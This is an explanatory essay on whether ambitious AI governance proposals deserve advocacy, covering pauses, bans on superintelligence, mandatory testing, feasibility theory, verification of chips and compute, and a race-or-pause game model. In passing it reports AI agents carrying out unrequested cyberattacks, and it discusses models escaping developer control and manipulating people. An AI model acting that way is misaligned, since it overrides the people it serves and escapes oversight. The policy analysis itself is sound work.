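# Which unlikely AI governance proposals deserve a place on the agenda

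## The proposals and the dispute over promoting them

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is modest, such as rules that make developers publish their safety tests or report accidents. A few proposals would stop the most advanced work altogether, by treaty or under criminal law, because their supporters think that work could end in a catastrophe as large as human extinction. These proposals have powerful opponents and, for now, poor prospects. Advocates have limited money, time and credibility, so they have to decide whether to use any of it on a measure that will probably fail.

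The first demand of this kind to reach a wide public was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The signatories asked laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. No leading laboratory paused, and no government intervened.

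The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at practically all intellectual work, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of signatories in the tens of thousands. These include more than 800 prominent figures, according to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute. A laboratory could have honoured the 2023 letter on its own by waiting six months, but only governments can impose a prohibition. By the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had written versions of one into bills.

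### Frontier training and computing power

All these people worry about frontier training, which means training AI models more capable than any that exist. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous quantities of data while a program adjusts the billions of numerical settings inside it until its output improves. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros), according to the figures that Scher and colleagues use.

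Governments can regulate computing on this scale more easily than algorithms, which people can email across borders. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, so officials can count the chips, track shipments and look for the electricity they use.

Limits on computing power become less effective over time because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continues, a fixed cap of C operations permits, after t years, whatever would take C × 3ᵗ operations today, so the cap becomes ten times as permissive in a little over two years. A single invention can also produce a large saving. They quote an estimate that the transformer, the design underneath today's language models, reduced the computation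 needed 7.2-fold. A government that limits computing power therefore has to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms too. Scher and colleagues favour restricting research, while conceding that this is "normally a bad idea".

### What each kind of restraint would stop

A pause would halt frontier training for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Whether it covers a particular training run usually depends on the run's size. For example, a company that has its chips ready and wants to train a model larger than any before it would not be allowed to start.

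A ban on superintelligence legally prohibits building AI that far exceeds human ability, either with no end date or until someone shows that it is safe. Our company may still build any system that falls short of the legal definition, so the wording of that definition matters a great deal. Pacing slows frontier development by rule or agreement without stopping it. For example, a regulator might require a minimum interval between very large training runs. Under mandatory testing, the company may train any model it likes, but it must submit the finished model to examiners, and the government can forbid its release.

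Testing differs from the other proposals in its timing. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments must control every use of that model as well as the training of new ones, and controls on use are more invasive. Supporters of testing answer that nobody can write good rules for a danger without knowing what form it will take.

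### Good, likely, worth promoting

People who argue about these measures tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether a proposal is good, meaning that the world would be better off if it became law and people obeyed it. The second is whether it is likely to be adopted. A proposal is adopted when it becomes binding law, a treaty or a commitment that its makers keep. Its political feasibility is the likelihood that it would be adopted and last if the relevant people tried. The third question is whether to promote it, which means spending effort on getting it onto the agenda (the set of proposals that decision-makers are seriously considering at a given time) or through a legislature.

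The reception of a British bill to ban superintelligence shows how easily people can confuse whether a proposal is good, whether it is likely to be adopted, and whether it is worth promoting. The government said the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, which is a judgment about whether it is good. The law firm Pinsent Masons observed in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills from individual members of Parliament very rarely become law, which bears on whether it is likely to pass. Neither remark settles whether Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced it, made good use of his chance to introduce a bill.

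Whether a measure is good and whether it is worth campaigning for are separate questions. An excellent measure that is sure to pass gains nothing from one more campaigner. A measure with almost no chance of passing might still be worth a campaign if the campaign changes what other politicians feel obliged to offer, but the campaign might do harm if it makes them back away from related proposals.

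Four proposals cover most of the range, and three of them look unlikely to pass soon. The fourth, mandatory testing, has better prospects and is included for comparison.

### An international halt

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit where Scher and colleagues work. Under this draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

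So that compliance could be checked, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and let inspectors into data centres. Any computing power beyond that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, would have to be kept at a monitored site. The states would also restrict research aimed at more capable general systems. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. If a country defied the agreement, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its project. People could still use existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would continue.

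The cap is low enough to rule out new training runs on a scale that was already ordinary in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 exceeds it about fourfold, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B about fivefold. Scher and colleagues defend the low cap by arguing that nobody knows which scale is dangerous and that setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

This is technically a pause, since it would end once certain conditions were met, but those conditions are demanding and could take decades to meet. They may include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and firm controls on misuse. Its proponents acknowledge that a five-year halt "might reduce risk substantially" but might also fall short.

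Scher and colleagues base their case for a halt on how governments treat smaller risks. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry, among others, to guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. A reader who thinks the chance is a tiny fraction of that will object to the drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge: lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, costs to industry and markets, secrets leaked through inspections, and some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They add that a halt would also help with misuse and mass unemployment, so people who don't share their fear of extinction could still want one.

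No government was sponsoring the draft in December 2026, and Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will does not exist. But Lord Hunt of Kings Heath raised the general idea in the British Parliament on 29 January 2026, when he asked ministers what plans they had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026).

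### A statutory ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

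An earlier definition of superintelligence set a much lower bar than the introduced bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released before the bill was introduced, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that on the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals people in all areas. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that Astra was illegal. The introduced version leaves developers more room, although lawyers will also be able to dispute the meaning of "most domains or tasks."

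A new cabinet-level department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking the same ban abroad.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, still considered it unlikely to become law because the Republican-controlled Congress had failed to agree on much weaker rules and the president had resisted calls for more oversight. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

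The British counterpart, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is the draft behind Sobel's proposal. It covers an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Its definition differs in that it includes no test of intelligence. It closely follows Sobel's argument in PoliticsHome that such a system would be "a threat actor in its own right".

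In practice, the draft would affect developers mainly through its rules on what it calls precursors. Some of these are skills that a model can exercise without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. If a developer's work materially improves a model in one of these skills, the draft presumes a substantial risk of building superintelligence, and a developer who then failed to give that risk due consideration would be guilty of recklessness. The draft also makes it a crime to pursue the automation of AI research. Frontier models improve at hacking with nearly every generation, and leading laboratories already use AI to do a growing share of their research, so the law would restrict ordinary frontier development long before anyone came near superintelligence. Supporters may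 consider this its chief merit, though companies certainly would not. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies would face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would order the destruction of the offending models. The draft also binds the government.

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Stan reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to seek a treaty. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November. Bills of this type almost always run out of parliamentary time without government backing, and this one had not become law by early December. Figueiredo (2026) reported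 in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

### A pause by one country alone

The American bill would also require companies to stop work on advanced AI immediately, until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the pause would therefore have a reason to build the department quickly. After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter. Stan reports that the sponsors define advanced AI as systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more. That threshold is ten times MIRI's, and new training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's would fall below it.

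An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), would come close to a one-country pause by stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards on AI. Sanders introduced it on 25 March, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Companies could still train whatever their existing data centres could handle, so the bill would limit the growth of frontier training without directly halting any of it.

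If one country stops alone, others will carry on. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor a halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Even if the United States and China both halted, the next most advanced country would catch up within a couple of years unless the two enforced the halt worldwide. Company leaders have also made their support conditional. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and a month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar about slowing down.

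Defenders of domestic action mostly see it as a way to start international cooperation. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national prohibition as a first step toward an international agreement. Sanders told Cappelletti that the worst dangers would require cooperation with China, and compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. On that view, six months is the wrong measure of a national pause, because its value would depend mainly on whether it brought other governments into negotiations, which nobody has tested for AI.

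### Mandatory testing with power to block release

For comparison, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has made a proposal that is more likely to be adopted. Its 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a US law covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Outside evaluators would review the results. If a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, the government could block or deter its release, with fines that scale with the company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeat offences.

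Amodei, in an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The examiners could be civil servants or private bodies licensed by the government, and the law would need protections against political favouritism. He says he did not ask for this sooner because in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too vague for anyone to know what to test for, and a premature law might have added pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. In the meantime, Anthropic backed transparency laws, which California, New York and Illinois passed. Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

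The scheme's power over release can come too late for two of the dangers it lists. A model can escape its developers' control or accelerate AI research inside the company that made it, before anyone applies to release it. Anthropic also sells frontier models and could keep training them under these rules. Its judgement of what governments will accept may still be right, but its commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence.

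Anthropic says the power to block releases goes beyond existing law and the bills then before Congress. A bill summary from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a milder proposal, a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI. Amodei welcomed an executive order from the Trump administration as an incremental step. Congress had not enacted mandatory testing with a power to block release by December 2026, so "more likely" here means more likely than bans and treaties and is not a forecast that it will pass.

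### The dispute

Advocates who agree that frontier AI is dangerous still disagree about what to ask for. Some ask for what can pass. Amodei says the transparency laws and chip export controls that Anthropic used to seek were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". Common Dreams reported that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress introduced a bill that would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for AI agents. Others ask for what they believe is needed, whatever its chances of passing. Sanders said that when faced with a cliff, "You hit the brakes." Scher and colleagues also think a halt is needed but don't expect one immediately, and much of their effort goes into preparing a text for when world leaders want it, with smaller steps that governments could take first. Campaigners for modest rules can reply that a ban with no votes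 protects nobody, and campaigners for the ban can reply that a modest law may use up the attention a serious one would need. Both replies depend on guesses about how politicians and the public respond to demands, and about how well anyone can predict that a proposal will fail.

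## What makes a proposal unlikely, and how well anyone can tell

Critics of an AI pause usually call it infeasible, and its supporters usually answer that it is only difficult. They disagree partly about politics and computer chips, and partly because "feasible" can mean different things. *The feasibility issue*, Southwood's survey of the philosophical literature, describes three main accounts of the term, based on cost, probability and possibility.

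On the cost account, a proposal is feasible if people can achieve it without undue cost. Southwood objects that something can be extremely costly and still achievable. Nobody needs to deliberate about an option that can't be achieved, but a ruinous option may still be the best available. A minister who calls a pause infeasible because it would delay new medicines has given a reason to think the pause is bad, without addressing whether it could happen.

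An outcome can be feasible but very unlikely. Australia could easily invade Tuvalu, yet it almost certainly won't, so the simplest probability account, which equates feasibility with the chance that something will happen, also fails. Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan therefore proposed a conditional version, in which an outcome is feasible for an agent that would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. Under this version, the Australian government could resettle refugees on its own soil, although it doesn't want to, but it could not stamp out recreational drugs however hard it tried.

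The conditional version splits a forecast into two factors. If nobody adopts a pause by accident, then

P(adoption) = P(they try) × P(they succeed, given that they try).

"It will never happen" may refer to the first factor and "it could be done" to the second, so both may be true.

Southwood also gives a counterexample to the conditional version. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot even try to save a man drowning among them. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue counts as feasible on this account, which strikes many philosophers as wrong. Legislators who expect to lose their seats if they vote for a pause are in a milder version of his position, because they can try but probably won't.

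### Hard limits, soft limits and the frontier

Possibility accounts start from the obstacles. Holly Lawford-Smith, partly in work with Pablo Gilabert, divides these into hard and soft constraints. According to Wiens's summary of her view in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (2014), hard constraints are logic and the laws of nature, and they rule a proposal out. Soft constraints include money, technology, institutions and culture. These can change, so they only make a proposal less likely, and we can use them to rank proposals by feasibility.

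A pause passes the hard test, since no law of physics stops a company from switching off a training run. Nearly every other policy proposal passes too, which is why Lawford-Smith herself expects the test to rule out little in politics. Wiens thinks the division is too sharp in any case, because there must be some limit to the money, institutional capacity and motivation that people can muster, even if nobody can tell exactly where it is.

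His alternative borrows from economics. A production possibility frontier marks the limit of what combinations of goods an economy can make with its labour, capital and materials. Wiens also counts technology, institutions and what people can be motivated to do as inputs. A state of affairs is feasible only if people could reach it with the resources they have now or could build up from those. Governments can therefore move the frontier. If they train inspectors and fund research on monitoring chips this year, they expand the range of agreements they could make in three years, though they give up whatever else the money would have bought.

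Wiens's second conclusion is less encouraging for advocates of unlikely proposals. He argues that we can't reasonably expect pursuing a political ideal as a long-term target to lead us to the best achievable outcome. A campaigner whose long-term goal is a permanent ban on superintelligence still has to show that each step towards it is an improvement.

### For whom, by when, and holding what fixed

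Calling Sobel's bill "infeasible" means very little unless we say for whom. As a backbencher, he has almost no chance of getting it through Parliament, however hard he works, but a prime minister with a secure majority could probably pass the same text.

An international pause is harder to analyse because no single agent could try to bring it about. Southwood warns that the members of a group may be unable to work together in the way success requires, even when each could do its part. The US and Chinese governments could each order a halt tomorrow, but whether they could halt together depends on whether each can convince the other that it will stop.

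A proposal's likelihood also depends on the deadline. A treaty that relies on inspectors counting chips could start soon, but one that relies on tamper-proof chips has to wait until engineers build them. A forecaster who assumes that Congress and the leaders in Beijing will stay the same, and that no serious accident will happen, will give a much lower probability than one who allows for a change in either government or an accident.

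What we should hold fixed when judging feasibility depends on why we are asking. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that people use feasibility judgements for several purposes, including choosing which options to discuss, comparing them, predicting events and assigning blame. A senator's unwillingness to vote for a pause counts as an obstacle when we predict whether the pause will pass, but it doesn't excuse the senator, because then every refusal would justify itself. Carey's distinction explains how a politician can be right that a measure won't pass and still be responsible for helping to defeat it.

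### Could anyone check?

Technical feasibility depends mostly on verification, since neither the United States nor China would halt AI development just because the other promised to. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how such governments could check on each other if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

Finding the chips is the easier half. Countries would declare their data centres, and inspectors would count the chips, check random samples and install cameras. None of this needs new technology. New chips are easier still to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away. It may be quicker to seal existing chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor, which they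 think would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

It is harder to show that chips in a known building aren't carrying out a forbidden training run. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work, but only in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting how much data can enter and leave small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have enough bandwidth to answer users' questions but too little to join a large training run.

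One survey of verification mechanisms concludes that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology, although most of the mechanisms need years of research. But this conclusion assumes worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It concerns what governments could do if they were already determined to act, so it isn't evidence that they will have that determination.

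*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ones that matter most for a pause are listed below.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Confirm what is in a declared data centre | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Reveal large computing sites | Deployable now, for coarse detection |
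| Chip registry | Follow each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location tracking | Show where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations performed | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Show how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval | Stop a large run unless every party signs | Speculative |

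Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. Even some of the better-rated tools have limits. For example, software can already identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers measured this with cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes avoiding the engineering problem by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This may well work, but it replaces a technical difficulty with a political one, since each government would have to open its most valuable companies to enough scrutiny to satisfy its main rival.

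### Would anyone agree to it, or enforce it?

Enemies have accepted intrusive inspections before. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Barnett, who works at MIRI and favours keeping the option of a halt open, still thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such measures for AI today. Leaders might accept them if they came to see them as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

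Enforcement could fail even if a government detects a secret training run, because it might fear the remedies (sanctions or, at the extreme, military force) more than the violation. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably be worried enough to act against another country's. I think this is a fair point about sanctions but doesn't hold as a general rule, because governments often accept sacrifices at home for goals they wouldn't risk a war over.

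A purely domestic ban is far easier to enforce, because the offenders are companies with offices, bank accounts and employees within reach of the courts.

### When a pause would serve a state's own interest

The usual political objection to a pause is that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues tested this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), using a game in which two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both.

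The result depends mainly on C, the cost of that catastrophe, measured so that winning safely is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing. Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), p the rival's chance of winning if both states behave alike, and B the speed gained by racing, which equals (1 − s) divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. A state then does best to pause in two cases:

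- if its rival pauses, when C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1;
- even if its rival races, when C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × p − 1.

For two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If both governments think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, they race. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses regardless of what the other does. In the middle region, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", pausing together and racing together are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do.

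If one side has a large lead, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, and C is 3, the leader does best to pause whatever happens, and the laggard does best to race past it. But a smaller prize for winning or greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a joint pause easier to sustain. In the evenly matched case, cutting W to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8.

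The model appears to favour a pause for anyone who takes human extinction seriously, since they will put C far above 8.9, but its assumptions are generous to pausing. In the model, two states that pause keep their usual chances of winning and face no risk of catastrophe, so "pausing" resembles slow and perfectly safe development more than a halt. The formula for B also ties speed to danger, so a state that takes little risk by racing gains little speed. The model therefore cannot represent a government that believes it can race quickly and fairly safely, a belief many opponents of a pause hold.

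Roussel and colleagues add that governments increasingly perceive the danger, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among their evidence. Ansari notes that the order was revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven co-authors on the Roussel paper are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The paper refutes the claim that a pause must always be against a state's interest, but it offers much weaker support for the claim that a pause is getting closer.

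### Does waiting make it harder?

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the best freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

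Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a violator needs. MIRI's draft is based on a threefold yearly saving, the bottom of the range that Barnett cites, which goes up to 60-fold. Ansari quotes an estimate that the most secure monitoring hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few places.

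Three of the four developments that Barnett considers reversible are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and weak deterrence. This complicates the case for urgency, because a frightening accident could raise political feasibility within weeks, even though technical feasibility may well decline each year. A pause could therefore become more likely for a while even as it becomes harder to carry out. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and recommends acting early for that reason. A sceptic could accept Barnett's list of developments and still doubt that this point is near.

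### Putting a number on it

Roussel and colleagues derive conditions under which states would want a pause, and Scher and Thiergart estimate what is possible once states want one, but neither gives a probability that a pause will happen. Anyone who wants one has to estimate it themselves, and the natural method is to break the event into steps.

Suppose a pause by 2030 requires four steps: Washington seeks one, Beijing agrees in principle, the two governments settle on inspections, and the agreement holds for a year. If a forecaster gives each step a one-in-four chance, a figure invented for illustration, multiplying them gives 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 per cent. That seems low enough to justify working on something else.

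The multiplication is correct only if the steps are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of a serious AI accident that alarms both governments. Each step has a 70 per cent chance of happening after an accident and a 10 per cent chance without one. Averaged over the two cases, each step still has a 25 per cent chance. But the chance of all four is now 0.25 × 0.7⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴, or about 6 per cent, which is about 15 times the result of the simple multiplication.

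The forecaster mistakenly treated the later steps as independent of the earlier ones. If Washington has sought a pause, an accident has probably happened, so Beijing is much more likely to agree than it seems today. The correct calculation is roughly 0.25 × 0.52 × 0.67 × 0.69.

Barnett's analysis gives reason to expect such links, since many of the obstacles he identifies cause or worsen one another. Worse relations between the United States and China, for example, would make it harder to track chips, agree on inspections and punish violations. But correlation doesn't always help the advocate. In the game above, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, so conditions that favour the first step can make the second less likely.

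Base rates can check this kind of reasoning. Only a few in every hundred bills introduced in the US Congress become law, and estimates for a ban that the government opposes should start below that average. But the figure covers one bill in one Congress. Legislators often introduce bills to make a point, and the text of a failed bill may be absorbed into a larger law. A proposal with a 2 per cent chance in each two-year Congress would have almost a 10 per cent chance over ten years if the attempts were independent, and a lower chance if the same opponents blocked it every time.

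### What past restraint can tell us

The history of military technology gives a different base rate. Governments have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. American engineers worked on nuclear-powered aircraft until the cost and danger ended the project.

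Lists of technologies that were held back are a poor basis for estimating how often restraint succeeds. Our impressions probably understate the rate, because technologies that nobody built leave few traces while failures of arms control are famous. The lists are biased the other way, because their compilers look for cases of restraint and nobody has counted the comparable technologies that went ahead. The reasons a technology was held back can also be uncertain. Some lists attribute the decline of early electric cars to fashion, but weak batteries may explain it just as well.

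The number of past cases matters less than how closely they resemble AI, and even the closest are not especially similar. Many involve one or two countries, and stopping one country might not slow AI much overall. Several of the abandoned projects had distant and doubtful rewards, whereas AI companies earn money from each generation of models while they train the next. The cases disprove the general claim that "someone will always build it", but we can't use them to tell whether a pause has a 2 or a 20 per cent chance.

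### When the doubter is part of the obstacle

Some of the people who call a pause infeasible could make it more feasible by supporting it. The most prominent, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His reasons were that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop".

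The second and third reasons concern whether a pause is good. Only the first concerns whether it is feasible, and only if we assume that authoritarian states would carry on regardless. Amodei made that assumption on another occasion, when he said that America's adversaries would not stop and that trillions of dollars of capital stood against even slight restraint. His promise to stop also concedes that Anthropic could halt on its own, though he doubts that everyone else would join.

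In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argues for an AI slowdown. He says one "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and his plan ends with an attempt at coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

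That plan would face many of the same obstacles as a pause. Barnett observes that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow AI as to halt it. If Beijing would never accept inspections, neither a pause nor a strict global speed limit would work. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also accepts that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The two proposals therefore differ mainly in how much the participants, including Amodei, would have to give up.

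Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has told investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but a sincere refusal lowers the chance of a pause as much as a cynical one.

If a leading company publicly calls a pause infeasible, how much that lowers the chance of a pause depends on which game the countries are in. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, an Anthropic report treats a pause as worthwhile only if leading laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under verification. If each party's willingness to pause depends on the others', the situation resembles the "Trust" region, where expectations decide the outcome,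 and the company's statement helps make a pause infeasible. If Beijing would race in any case, the statement changes very little.

Even in the first situation, people can have honest reasons to hold back. Wiens notes that well-meaning people may refuse to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do their part. Amodei's endorsement would not give him that assurance about China, but it might shift opinion in Washington, where American companies have far more influence, and so raise the odds of the first step in the chain. "Infeasible" may well be a correct prediction for the next year or two, but it is partly circular as Amodei's reason for withholding support, because the prediction rests in part on his own opposition.

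In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The attempt would serve as a rough test of Beijing's intentions, providing evidence that modelling cannot. It would have to be quick if MIRI's estimate is right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

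## How a proposal moves from the fringe to the agenda

Lifland's test of Beijing's intentions could begin only if an American president wanted to run it, and the president in office in 2026 has resisted much weaker measures. Political scientists have long studied how politicians take up ideas they once ignored. Many start from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in the United States.

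### Problems, policies and politics

Kingdon concluded that governments notice problems, compare possible solutions and choose between them in separate processes, which he called streams, rather than in sequence, and that policy changes markedly only when the streams meet. He adapted the idea from a 1972 model of decisions in organisations, which portrayed organisations as full of people looking for problems to attach their favourite solutions to.

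The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials think they should do something about. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) explains that officials can attend to very few of these at once and that their attention shifts abruptly from one to the next. Political scientists call a disaster that attracts this attention a focusing event. Many disasters change nothing, though. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports Thomas Birkland's finding that a disaster's effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act.

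In the policy stream, specialists such as civil servants, academics, congressional staff and lobbyists work out what governments could do. Kingdon compared their proposals to molecules colliding and combining in the primeval soup before life began. "Ideas are floated, bills introduced, speeches made", he wrote in a passage that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces, and then people amend the proposals and float them again. He called this process "softening up". It can take years, and it produces more new combinations of old parts than wholly new ideas. Sanders and Casar's bill, for instance, combines a ban, a temporary halt and a licensing scheme, and other people had already proposed versions of all three.

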